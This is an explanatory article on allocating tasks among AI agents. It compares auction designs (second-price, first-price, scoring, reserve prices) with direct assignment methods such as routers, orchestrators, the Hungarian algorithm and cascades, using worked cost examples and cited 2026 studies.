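# Allocating tasks among AI agents: when to hold an auction and when to assign directly

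## The allocation problem and the two ways to solve it

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which agent should do which piece of work. Economists and computer scientists have studied it for decades, with firms, workers, robots or processors as the agents. Since about 2025, the agents have increasingly been AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, such as repairing software or searching documents, with little supervision.

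For example, a small software company might regularly need to handle customers' bug reports, find documents for staff, and write short product notices for marketing. It can use a large, expensive agent, a medium one, or a small, cheap one. The figures below are illustrative. Each cell gives the agent's chance of success, the cost of the attempt, and the average gain after subtracting that cost.

| Task and its value | Large agent | Medium agent | Small agent |
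|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug ($10) | 90% at $2.00: gain $7.00 | 70% at $0.50: gain $6.50 | 40% at $0.10: gain $3.90 |
| Find a document ($1) | 100% at $0.80: gain $0.20 | 100% at $0.50: gain $0.50 | 100% at $0.30: gain $0.70 |
| Draft a notice ($1) | 98% at $0.40: gain $0.58 | 95% at $0.10: gain $0.85 | 70% at $0.02: gain $0.68 |

The large agent is at least as likely to succeed as the others on every row, and yet it should get only the bug.

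A task here is one piece of work that a single agent can take on and that either succeeds or fails. Its value, V, is what success is worth to the party that wants the work. Its cost, c, is what the attempt uses up (mostly computing), and the agent incurs it even if the attempt fails. The last figure in each cell is Vp − c, where p is the chance of success. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) call this quantity expected social welfare in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*. Welfare is the value of the work done minus what it cost to do, whoever gains. Payments cancel out. If the company pays r for the job, it is left with Vp − r on average and the agent's owner with r − c, which add up to Vp − c whatever r is. Payment still matters a great deal because it determines who gains, and therefore how everyone behaves.

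The right choice between the same two agents can change with the value of the task. According to *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), the better but more expensive agent is worth using when the value of the task times the difference in success rates exceeds the difference in cost. For the bug, the large agent adds $10 × 0.2 = $2.00 in expected value and costs $1.50 more, so it is the better choice. The medium agent would be the better choice if the fix were worth less than $7.50.

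Fradkin and Krishnan treat an agent as a combination of model, tools, working environment and whatever its operator has supplied. In their experiments, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 software-repair tasks in an environment where it could run tests and revise its work, and 24 in a more basic one. Choosing the right one of six models for each task in the first environment would have raised the total to 42, so allocation could have added at most five tasks to the result of GPT-5.2, the best single model. Allocation had more room to reduce cost. Across a larger set of 93 tasks, the six models, all since superseded, had pass rates between 75% and 81%, but their use of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) ranged from about 4,000 to about 56,000 per attempt.

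### Choosing directly and asking for bids

The assigner is the person or program that decides which agent gets a task. Under direct assignment, the assigner uses information it already has to pick an agent, without asking for bids. A rule such as "bugs to the large agent, searches to the small one" is enough, and a program that applies such a rule, fixed or learned, is a router. An orchestrator is a language model that splits up a larger job and hands out the parts. Fradkin and Krishnan built a simple central chooser to compare with their auction. It made a single call to a language model, which read the task descriptions, the list of available workers, hints about cost and notes on each worker's reputation, and then named a worker for each task.

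The alternative is an auction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form for language-model agents. An orchestrator announces a task and its requirements, the candidates submit bids with an estimated completion time, a confidence level and a cost, and the best bid wins.

The reason to hold an auction is to use agents' private information, which is information about their own cost or chance of success that the assigner lacks. The assigner can see all nine cells in the table, but in practice it may know that the small agent fixes 40% of bugs without knowing whether it can fix this one. Chen and colleagues object that a central router bears the risk of failure while having less information about the models than their providers do, and that it must profile every new model before sending it work. These objections matter only if the agents have useful information and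 their bids convey it.

### Prices, bids and reserves

An auction is a set of rules, and small changes in the rules change the best way to bid. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020), the rules determine, for example, whether bids are open or closed, how many times participants can bid, and whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest. The document search is a convenient example because all three agents are sure to succeed and differ only in cost, at 80, 50 and 30 cents.

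In a procurement auction, or reverse auction, each agent bids a price for doing the task, and the lowest or otherwise best bid wins. The small agent can bid the lowest, so it should get the search.

In a first-price auction, the winner receives what it asked for. Asking 30 cents would leave the small agent with no profit, so it asks for more, perhaps 45, guessing that the medium agent will not go below 50. Bidding less favourably than one's real cost or value in order to make a profit is called bid shading. The small agent may lose the job by asking too much. If it asks for 55 and the medium agent asks for 52, the medium agent gets the job and spends 50 cents on a search the small agent could have done for 30.

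In a second-price auction the lowest ask still wins, but the best losing ask sets the price. The small agent asks 30 cents, its real cost, and receives 50. It has no reason to ask for anything else. A higher ask can't raise its payment, which depends on the rival's ask, and might lose it a profitable job. A lower ask changes the outcome only if a rival has asked for less than 30 cents, and then the small agent would win the job at a loss. In a truthful mechanism like this one, an agent does best by reporting its real cost or value, whatever the others report.

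A reserve price is the highest price the assigner will pay for a task. With a reserve of 40 cents in the second-price auction, the small agent receives 40 cents instead of 50. With a reserve of 25 cents, no agent takes the task, and the company and the small agent miss out on the combined 70 cents they would have gained from the search.

A posted price replaces bidding with a fixed offer. If the company offers 60 cents, the large agent refuses and the other two would accept. The offer does not reveal which of those two is cheaper, and if the medium agent answers first, the search costs 20 cents more than necessary. *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* (Einav, Farronato and colleagues, 2018) models the choice as a trade-off between competitive price discovery and convenience, and finds that evidence from eBay is consistent with the model. Sellers on eBay and elsewhere online began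 with auctions and now mostly post prices.

In a forward auction, agents instead pay for the right to do a task and then collect its reward. If the finished search earns $1, the right to do it is worth 70 cents to the small agent, 50 to the medium agent and 20 to the large agent. Under second-price rules, the small agent bids 70 cents, pays 50, spends 30 on the work and keeps 20 of the $1 reward, the same profit as in the procurement version. The two forms are therefore equivalent for a single task, but the forward form is more convenient for a chain of steps. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has each agent buy a half-finished task from the previous one, work on it and sell it to the next, until the last agent collects the reward.

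Choosing the lowest ask would give the bug to an agent that fails six times in ten. A scoring auction instead awards the task to the best combination of price, quality and other attributes. Chen and colleagues have each agent report a chance of success and a cost, compute V times the chance minus the cost, and take the highest positive score. Their payment rule extends the second-price idea. If the buyer accepts the work, the winner receives V minus the runner-up's score; if not, the winner owes the runner-up's score. The large agent would thus receive $3.50 for a good fix and owe $6.50 for a bad one. That averages $2.50 and leaves 50 cents after its costs, which equals its lead in score over the medium agent. Claiming a 100% chance of success would not raise the payment, which depends only on the buyer's verdict and the runner-up's score. Collecting $6.50 from an agent that has just failed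 is awkward, so Chen and colleagues suggest that each seller keep a deposit to cover it.

### One owner or several

People use the word auction for two quite different situations, and evidence from one does not automatically carry over to the other.

When all the agents belong to one owner, bids are a way of computing a good assignment and payments are just bookkeeping. The owner can instruct every agent to report its cost as accurately as it can. In Fradkin and Krishnan's live system, which they call market-like but not a real market, the operator paid all the running costs, valued each task at 90 internal credits, and fed the bids into a scoring formula. In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993), Wellman had already noted that a designer can program agents to take prices as given, even when there are so few agents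 that real traders would try to move the price. Agents can still misjudge their own chances of success, which spoils the assignment just as lying would.

When the agents belong to different owners, the auction must also work when each agent bids in its owner's interest. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) notes that computers on the internet belong to different people and "will likely do what is most beneficial to their owners". Its simplest method gives each task to the agent that reports the shortest time and pays that agent an amount equal to the second-shortest reported time. This is the second-price auction again, with time in place of money. The assigner now has to consider how much it pays as well as total welfare. In the document search, the small agent's 20 cents of profit would stay within the firm if the firm owned the agent, but it is a cost to the firm if the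 agent belongs to an outside supplier.

Legal ownership is probably the wrong test for whether agents will bid honestly, though. Gemp and colleagues controlled every agent in their experiments, yet for the first-price auctions they trained each agent's bidding program on that agent's own profit, and the programs learned to bid below their estimated values. For the second-price auctions, they fixed the bids at the agents' estimated values. A company that trains its in-house agents to maximise their separate earnings has the same problem as if the agents had different owners.

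### Thin and deep markets

A market is deep for a given task when many agents can compete closely for it, and thin when few can. How close their prices are matters as much as how many agents there are. The small agent's nearest rival for the search is 20 cents more expensive, and a second-price auction gives the small agent that difference as profit. If a fourth agent can do the search for 31 cents, the payment drops from 50 cents to 31. If the medium agent drops out instead, the payment rises to 80 cents, and if the large agent leaves too, only the reserve price limits it. Having fifty registered agents makes no difference if only one has access to the documents. The same company can therefore face a deep market for product notices and a thin one for bug fixes.

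Gemp and colleagues consider two extremes of competition. A lone bidder in their chain offers the minimum, so the agents that did the earlier steps receive too little to cover their costs. If the bidders are exact copies of the same agent, the two best bids are identical, so the winner makes no profit under second-price rules and an owner who bears any risk has no reason to take part. Nor would an owner enter a copy of its own agent as a competitor. Real markets with several owners should therefore fall between these extremes, with enough competition to keep bids above the minimum and enough difference between agents to leave the winner a profit. Someone who owns all the agents can ignore the zero-profit problem because they can tell the agents to take part.

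### From Contract Net to language models

Bidding for tasks among computers goes back to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). Smith wanted a way for processors with work to find idle processors suited to it, which he called the connection problem. A processor acting as manager announced a task, others bid, and the manager awarded a contract. In his example, a simulated network of sensors for tracking vehicles, the bids gave each sensor node's position and equipment but no price, and the manager chose a set of nodes that covered its area. The nodes were cooperative, so the protocol didn't have to guard against false bids. Smith also provided for direct assignment. A manager that had already identified the right node could send it a "directed contract" without an announcement or bids, and the node could refuse, giving its reason.

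Researchers brought money into task allocation during the 1990s. Wellman remarked that bidding in the original Contract Net had no economic notions, and credited Tuomas Sandholm with adding costs and prices. Wellman's own approach, market-oriented programming, sets up an artificial economy and takes its equilibrium as the solution to a planning problem. Each good has its own auction, the agents submit how much they would buy or sell at each price, and prices adjust until no agent wants to change its bids. On a transport-network problem, an economy of shippers alone settled on an inferior traffic pattern, but it reached the best one when profit-seeking carriers were added to run the routes. Nisan and Ronen's work, first presented in 1999, then focused on the self-interest of the machines' owners.

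Language-model agents revived the subject. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe agents of different owners paying one another for work and information, and consider auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among them. Working designs followed in 2026. *IEMAS* (2026) describes a double auction, in which both the clients with tasks and the agents submit bids, and each agent can handle a limited number of tasks at once. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions individual steps of a chain of reasoning to expert models and tools, and corrects the bidders' stated confidence before comparing bids. But bidding is still the exception. Gemp and colleagues (October 2026) describe a central controller, either an orchestrator or a fixed sequence of steps, as the dominant way to combine agents.

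## How to assign tasks directly

Direct assignment ranges from sending everything to one agent to computing the best match between many agents and many tasks. The methods differ mainly in how much the assigner has to know. It makes sense to start with the method that requires the least knowledge and move on only when its results fall short.

### One default agent

The assigner tests every candidate on the same sample of the assigner's tasks, calculates each agent's average gain (Vp − c, as before) and sends all later work to the agent with the highest average. This requires only one success rate and one average cost per agent, but the sample has to resemble the real work. If the software company gets bugs, searches and notices in equal numbers, the medium agent is the best default because it gains a total of $7.85 on one task of each type, against $7.78 for the large agent and $5.28 for the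 small one. If the company got two bugs for every one search and one notice, the large agent would gain the most.

Many working systems assign every task to a default agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, lists two that use one model throughout, mini-swe-agent and Agentless. A third, OpenHands, supports routing but uses a single model by default. A default agent is the wrong choice if its failures or unnecessary costs cluster in one kind of task.

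### A rule by task type

The next step up is a table that names an agent for each type of task. The assigner sorts a sample of tasks into types, runs every agent on each type and enters the agent with the highest average gain for that type. After that, it only has to recognise the type of each new task. With such a table, the company would send bugs to the large agent, searches to the small one and notices to the medium one. The total gain on one task of each type would be $8.55, which is 70 cents more than with the best default.

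The rule needs a success rate and a cost for every agent on every task type, each estimated from enough trials. With 20 trials, an agent whose true success rate is 70% can easily score 60% or 80%. The types also have to reflect what makes a task hard. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) warns against sorting tasks by length. "Is this contract valid?" is short but may require legal expertise, while copying every email address out of a long document is easy. The paper also recommends sending high-stakes categories to the strongest agent regardless of averages, because a good overall average can hide complete failure on a small, critical group of tasks.

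In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on coding tasks, using eight models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall average, but GLM-5 beat it 47% to 25% on algorithm design, and Qwen3-Max beat it 83% to 39% on test writing. The table gives average scores in percent. The familiar tasks belong to nine types that the routers had encountered before. The unfamiliar ones are longer jobs in which an agent has to plan, search files and debug.

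| Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.75 | 31.25 |
| One default agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 43.83 | 57.14 |
| Rule by task type | 47.50 | none available |
| Four lightweight trained routers | 46.16 to 47.26 | 8.93 to 21.43 |
| Router with a memory of past results | 49.98 | 62.50 |
| Best model for each task, in hindsight | 57.00 | 75.89 |

The rule that assigns tasks by type did slightly better than all four lightweight trained routers. It gives no guidance for a type of task that nobody has measured. It may also work poorly when tasks of the same type differ greatly in difficulty, and the usual remedy is to split the type.

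### A learned router

A learned router replaces the hand-made types with a prediction for each task. The assigner first runs every agent on the same large sample of tasks and records which ones succeed. A program turns each task's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The router estimates each agent's chance of success on a new task and picks the agent with the best estimated gain. The simplest version, the nearest-neighbour router, uses the agent's success rate on the most similar tasks in the sample as its estimate.

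More elaborate designs have added little. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and a nearest-neighbour router came second overall. Even the best were 10 to 30 points below a perfect router, which would always pick a model that succeeds if there is one. Increasing the training data more than tenfold, using larger embedding models and training those models for routing raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues favour the explanation that routers learn which models are generally strong, but not which one will answer a particular question correctly.

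*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. For a pool of 20 small models, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports the benchmark's average scores as 68.01% for the best single model, 71.94% for the best router and 91.64% for a perfect router. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight scores 73.10%, so most of what the routers achieve may come from distinguishing types of task, such as mathematics and code. In a separate test with 13 leading models, the best routers gained up to 4% in accuracy over the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several other routers didn't beat it.

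A router can predict success rates accurately on average and still save almost no money if it can't distinguish the tasks a cheap agent will complete from those it won't. Suppose a cheap agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and an expensive one on 99%. A router that predicts 90% for the cheap agent on every task is accurate on average, but Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that it has to send 89% of the tasks to the expensive agent to reach 98% overall. A good test is therefore to compare the router with a random mix of the same agents at the same cost. When they did this for a trained router on 2,500 mathematics questions, the router scored 96.28% and the random mix 96.32%.

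Developers can also check whether a router could help before building one. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, use a table of every model's score on every task to measure the gap between the best single model and a perfect router, and to count how many models tie for the best score on each task. Across 66 models, the gap was about 20 points on both GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. A simple router closed about 8% of the gap on Omni-MATH but did worse than the best single model on GPQA. They attribute this difference partly to ties, because 55% of the models shared the top score on a typical GPQA question, compared with 36% on Omni-MATH. Even the Omni-MATH gain was uncertain after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

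A router is most clearly failing when it scores below the default agent, as on the unfamiliar tasks in the table above, where the lightweight routers did worse than random choice. Overspending is a subtler sign. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that, as budgets grow, many routers increasingly choose the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would do as well. An assigner should therefore track both the success rate and how much work each agent gets.

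### An orchestrator or a planner

A language model can also choose the agent, but it needs much the same data. In the coding experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.41% as a router when it saw only the task, worse than always using the default agent. Given each model's past scores by task type, it reached 47.74%, about the same as the simple rule built from those scores. The reason to use a language model as an orchestrator is that it can also split up a job and change the plan as the work proceeds.

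*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of assigning tasks directly in CuisineWorld, a simulated kitchen where agents fetch ingredients, cook and deliver orders before a deadline. In the orchestrator design, one model chose every action for every agent. In the planner design, a strong model wrote a general plan and revised it only when an order arrived, finished or expired, while cheaper worker models chose their own actions. A third design had no central model. The results with six agents were as follows.

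| Design | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as orchestrator | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as planner, Llama 70B workers | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |
| Llama 70B agents on their own | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |

The orchestrator finished the most orders, but the planner finished the most per dollar. Part of the planner's advantage comes from using a cheaper model for most actions, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the benefit of planning. Comparing the planner with the unsupervised Llama agents isolates the effect of planning better, because the workers are the same. In that comparison, the plan nearly doubled the output at a lower total cost.

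The planner also had trouble judging during the game which workers were good. When Amayuelas and colleagues told it each worker model's past success rate, it completed more orders per dollar, especially when the team included weak workers. So whoever runs a planner should first measure the workers' success rates and include them in the planner's instructions. Idle workers and extra workers that add cost but no output are warning signs. With GPT-4o as orchestrator, four agents completed 48 orders and six completed 40.

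### The best assignment from a table of costs

The methods so far mostly treat each task separately. That stops working when agents have limited capacity, because giving an agent one task makes it unavailable for another. Suppose two agents can each take one task, at these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 10 |

An assigner that fills task 1 first gives it to A, the better agent for it. B then has to do task 2, for a total of 11. The best assignment gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, for a total of 4. A is better at both tasks, but using A instead of B saves 8 on task 2 and only 1 on task 1. If A could take both tasks, choosing the better agent for each would be best, for a total of 3.

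Ten agents and ten tasks allow over 3.6 million possible assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the number of agents. In the example, it first subtracts the lowest cost in each row from that row, which leaves 0 and 1 for A and 0 and 8 for B. It then does the same for each column, which leaves 0 and 0 for A and 0 and 7 for B. Every complete assignment uses exactly one cell from each row and column, so the subtractions (1, 2 and 1) lower every total by 4 and don't change which assignment is best. An assignment made up entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total, and here that is task 2 for A and task 1 for B. In larger tables, the algorithm may have to adjust the numbers further to produce such an assignment. Auction prices can lead to the same assignment.

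The method needs a cost for every pairing of agent and task. If agents can fail, the assigner should enter the expected gain instead and look for the highest total. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether language models could find the best assignment without the algorithm. Larger models did better but cost more, and some answers gave one agent two tasks, left a task out or misstated a cost. A short program gets this step right every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

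The quality of the assignment depends on the accuracy of the table. If B could do task 2 for 2, the best total would be 3, and the assignment above would exceed it by 1 with no visible sign of a problem. The assigner can find such errors by comparing the entries with actual costs and success rates, but only for pairings it has used.

### Tasks that keep arriving

In practice, tasks rarely arrive in one batch, and the best agent may have a long queue. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, describe a rule that weighs success rates against queues without any extra calls to a language model. Each agent keeps a queue for each type of task. When a task reaches the front at agent i, the agent calculates a score for passing it to each neighbour j:

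score = (backlog of i − backlog of j) + w × (success rate of j − success rate of i)

The backlog counts tasks waiting or in progress, and w sets how much success matters compared with waiting. If the best score is above 1, the task goes to the queue of the neighbour with that score. Otherwise agent i does the work itself. With w at 80, a neighbour whose success rate is 25 percentage points higher starts with a 20-point advantage, so it keeps receiving tasks until its backlog is 19 tasks longer. A task can move at most three times. The success rates come from a training period and then stay fixed, while the backlogs keep changing.

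Huang and colleagues tried this with three small models, Qwen, Mistral and Llama. On mathematics problems, routing by backlog alone gave an accuracy of 44.29%, because the weak agents got as much work as the strong one. With w at 80, accuracy rose to 73.57%. Qwen then gave about 99% of the final answers, so on these problems the rule was nearly the same as always using the best default agent. The work was more evenly spread on general knowledge questions, where Qwen gave 64% of the answers. Across three benchmarks, the mixed team averaged 66.52%, compared with 57.76% for AgentNet, an earlier system in which agents use a language model to decide where tasks go.

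DEALS also completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks per minute as AgentNet. Most of that speedup probably comes from running tasks in parallel, since AgentNet handles one task at a time and each DEALS agent could handle nine. If the rule is working badly, either queues will build up at the strong agents or accuracy will fall as work spills over to the weak ones. The assigner can then adjust w.

### Trying the cheap agent first

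All these methods usually pick an agent before any agent has attempted the task. A cascade instead gives the task to a cheap agent, checks the result and passes the task to a more expensive agent if the check fails. This avoids having to predict the task's difficulty but requires a good check.

Suppose the medium agent tries each of the company's bugs first, tests catch every bad fix, and the large agent can fix everything the medium one can. The medium agent costs 50 cents per bug and fixes 70% of them. The large agent handles the remaining 30% at $2.00 each, so the average cost is $1.10 per bug. Together they fix 90% of bugs, as the large agent would alone, and the average gain rises from $7.00 to $7.90. In general, a two-agent cascade saves money if the share of the cheap agent's results that pass the check exceeds its cost divided by the expensive agent's cost, which is 25% here.

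Putting the small agent in front of the medium one would add only another 10 cents. Bouchard (2026) found a similar pattern in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, which tested a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing. One reason is that low confidence in an answer often means the question is hard for every model, so the next cheap model is likely to fail too.

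Checks also cost money. Elbakoury and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna answer 1,319 school mathematics problems, used a second call to Luna to rate its confidence in each answer, and sent doubtful cases to the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol. This cascade got 97.95% of the problems right, against 97.88% for Sol alone. Using Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much as the cascade, or 2.70 times as much if the cost of the checks is left out. Sol was right on only 94.12% of the problems sent to it, because they were harder than average.

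A bad check lets wrong answers through while making a cascade look cheap. In a later test with much smaller models, 81% of the answers that one confidence check approved were wrong. A fixed rule that compared answers with the source material approved only 27% of first attempts, but all of those were right. The assigner should therefore inspect a sample of the accepted results. A falling acceptance rate is also a sign of trouble, and each failed check means waiting for a second agent.

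The check can happen while the cheap agent is still working. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that similar bug reports can come from either a typo or a fault spread over several modules. They let a cheap agent work for three turns, then had a small trained model read the record so far and estimate whether that agent would succeed. If the estimate was low, a stronger agent started the task over. They scored routers on a scale where 0 is no better than mixing the two agents at random and 1 means the strong agent's results at the cheap agent's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap agent, their method scored 0.78, about 0.15 more than a version that read only the bug report.

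### What direct assignment cannot see

An assigner can learn a lot about a task from trial runs, but less about the agents' circumstances. An outside supplier may have spare computers tonight, have a licence for the right database, or have fixed the same bug for another customer last week. None of this appears in the task description or the assigner's records. An assigner can ask for such facts without holding an auction, as DEALS does with backlogs. But the agents in DEALS cooperate, whereas a supplier that wants more work has a reason to understate its backlog.

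The records also go out of date. A provider can change a model without changing its name, as Elbakoury and colleagues note, and the mix of tasks can shift. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) adds that a router trained on one set of models becomes stale when models join or leave. The loss from outdated records can exceed the gain from routing. On the unfamiliar tasks in the coding experiments, an updated run of GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.00%, while the best router, using the earlier results, solved 62.50%.

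Continuous measurement helps with this. An assigner learns only about the agents it uses, so it should occasionally send a task to an agent that isn't its current first choice, though each experiment risks a worse result on a real task. Zhou and colleagues included two routers that updated their estimates after every task. On the unfamiliar tasks, these scored 46% and 50%, far above the lightweight routers that stayed fixed but still below the default agent's 57%. Even up-to-date measurements describe past work. If a supplier gained access to a useful archive this morning, its success rate won't reflect that until it has finished some tasks using the archive.

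## How to run an auction for one task

If the assigner asks for bids, a supplier that gained access to a useful archive this morning can offer a better price this afternoon. The usual way to ask still follows Contract Net, Smith's 1980 protocol. FIPA (2002), a standards body for software agents, turned it into a fixed set of messages: a call for proposals, a proposal or refusal from each agent, an acceptance or rejection, and a result or notice of failure. Smith's version had no prices, so the rules for choosing and paying a winner come from auction theory. The procedure has eight steps, with a choice at each.

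| Step | Main choice |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the task | How much detail to give, and what counts as success |
| 2. Announce it | To every agent, a selected group or just one |
| 3. Collect bids | How long to wait, and whether bids are binding |
| 4. Choose a winner | By price alone or by a score |
| 5. Award the task | Immediately or at the deadline |
| 6. Check the result | Which test to use, and who runs it |
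| 7. Pay | The winner's own price or one based on the runner-up's bid |
| 8. Try again if the winner fails | A new auction or the next-best bid |

### Describing and announcing the task

An announcement in Smith's protocol has four parts: the conditions an agent must meet to bid, a brief description of the task, a list of what the bid must contain, and a deadline. For one of the software company's bugs, the announcement might limit bidding to agents that can run the company's tests, describe a fault in the invoicing module, require each bid to include a price and a chance of success, and set a deadline of 90 seconds.

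Smith kept the task description short to reduce message length. Language-model agents need more detail because they have to estimate whether they can do the work. Fradkin and Krishnan gave models the full bug report and the commands that would later test the fix when asking for such estimates. More detail makes bidding use more tokens, since every bidder has to read it.

Including the test also settles what counts as success. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a film company whose contractor keeps reporting a high success rate. The contractor believes its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company disagrees. No payment rule can work properly until the two sides agree on a test.

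The assigner can send the announcement to every agent, to a selected group or to a single agent. Selecting a group saves messages if the assigner already knows which agents are suitable. If it knows only what makes an agent suitable, it can announce the task to everyone and rely on the eligibility conditions to exclude the rest. Smith also allowed for periods when nearly every agent is busy and most announcements go unanswered. Idle agents then announce that they are free, and an assigner with a suitable task waiting awards it directly.

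### Collecting the bids

Without a deadline, the assigner could wait indefinitely for an agent that never replies. FIPA's standard automatically rejects late proposals. Smith was less strict because ignoring a late bid from a cooperative node meant at worst a poorer choice of contractor. Accepting late bids from rival suppliers is riskier because a late bidder may have learned the others' prices.

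If no bids arrive, the assigner needs to know why. Smith let the assigner request an immediate reply from agents that were busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. If they are all busy, or all prefer other work, the assigner can wait and announce the task again. If they are all ineligible, waiting won't help, and the assigner should relax the eligibility conditions.

Bids are binding in both Smith's protocol and FIPA's standard. Smith's agents could have several bids open at once, so an agent might win several tasks and have to queue them. Smith considered letting agents refuse awards, which would take at least one more message per contract, and limiting each agent to one open bid, which would leave it idle while it waited for a decision. Binding bids are more important when suppliers are independent, because a supplier that can back out freely could bid on everything and keep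 only the most profitable jobs.

The assigner can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives or compare all the bids at the deadline. JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, a ready-made software component for running the protocol, supports both. An early award saves time, but the assigner may miss a better bid, and it can't calculate a second price until all the bids are in. FIPA also has a version with several rounds, in which the assigner rejects some bidders and invites the others to improve their offers. This may lower the price, although agents that expect another round have a reason not to make their best offer in the first.

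### Working out a break-even bid

Before bidding, an agent should calculate the lowest price at which the job is worth taking. Fradkin and Krishnan use a contract that pays the agent only if it succeeds and charges it a penalty if it fails. The agent bears the cost of the attempt in either case. If p is its chance of success, its average profit is

p × price − (1 − p) × penalty − cost

The break-even bid is the price that makes this zero:

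break-even bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

Suppose an attempt costs the agent $0.20, the penalty for failure is $2 and the agent has an 80% chance of success. The penalty adds an average of $0.40 per attempt, so the agent needs to earn an average of $0.60 per attempt to break even. Since it is paid only 80% of the time, it must bid $0.60 / 0.8 = $0.75. The table shows how quickly the bid rises as the chance of success falls.

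| Chance of success | Break-even bid with no penalty | Break-even bid with a $2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.21 | $0.32 |
| 80% | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| 50% | $0.40 | $2.40 |
| 25% | $0.80 | $6.80 |

Paying agents only when they succeed discourages those that are likely to fail from bidding. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simplest model, each agent knows before bidding whether it can do the task. An agent that can't do it would lose money at any price, so the cheapest capable agent wins. If the assigner paid for attempts instead, an agent that can't do the task could still profit.

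The formula works only if the agent estimates its chance of success accurately. Suppose the true chance is 80%. An agent that estimates 95% would ask for 32 cents and, at that price, lose about 35 cents per attempt. One that estimates 50% would ask for $2.40 and probably not get the job. The evidence is mixed on whether language models can estimate their own chances well enough.

### Why a second-price auction is truthful

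Suppose three agents are certain to complete a task, at costs of $4, $6 and $9. If each asks for its real cost in a second-price auction, the $4 agent wins and receives $6. None of them can do better by asking for a different amount. The next table shows why, using the $6 agent's profit for three different asks, depending on its rivals' lowest ask.

| The $6 agent's ask | Lowest rival ask: $4 | $5 | $7 | $9 |
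|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $0 | −$1 | $1 | $3 |
| $6.00 (its real cost) | $0 | $0 | $1 | $3 |
| $8.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3 |

The honest ask does at least as well as the others in every column. The same holds for any agent with cost c when the lowest rival ask is m. If the agent wins, its profit is m − c, whatever it asked for. So it wants to win if m is above c and to lose if m is below c. Asking for exactly c achieves both, and the agent doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do.

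Ramchurn and colleagues state the general condition behind this result: an agent's report may affect its payment only by changing who gets the task. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same principle to workflows with several steps, where a provider's ask can affect how much of the work it wins. The payment depends on how much work the provider would have kept at each higher ask. With a single task, the $4 agent would have kept the job at any ask up to $6, so it receives its cost of $4 plus $2, which adds up to the second price of $6.

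The argument also works with a single bidder if a reserve price replaces the rival's ask. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which each model bid alone against a reserve drawn at random between zero and $1. The assigner must fix the reserve before seeing the bid. Otherwise it could set the reserve just above the bid, which would give the agent a reason to ask for more than its cost.

### The case for a first-price auction

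Under first-price rules, the $4 agent would make no profit by asking for $4, so it has to decide how much to add. Suppose each agent knows only that its two rivals' costs could be anything from zero to $10, with every amount equally likely. If its rivals follow the same strategy, each agent does best by adding a third of the difference between its cost and $10, so the $4 agent should ask for $6. Asking for $5 would win 56% of the time, for an average profit of 56 cents. Asking for $6 would win 36% of the time, for an average of 72 cents, and asking for $7 would win 20% of the time, for an average of 61 cents.

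The other two agents would ask for $7.33 and $9.33, so the cheapest agent still wins. It receives $6, as it would in the second-price auction. The two payments happen to match for these three costs, but under these assumptions the average payment over all possible costs is $5 under both rules.

When agents shade their bids by different amounts, a more expensive agent may beat a cheaper one, as in the document search. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that first-price auctions are fully efficient when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, but that AI agents' distributions usually differ. The size of the welfare loss depends mainly on how closely the agents compete.

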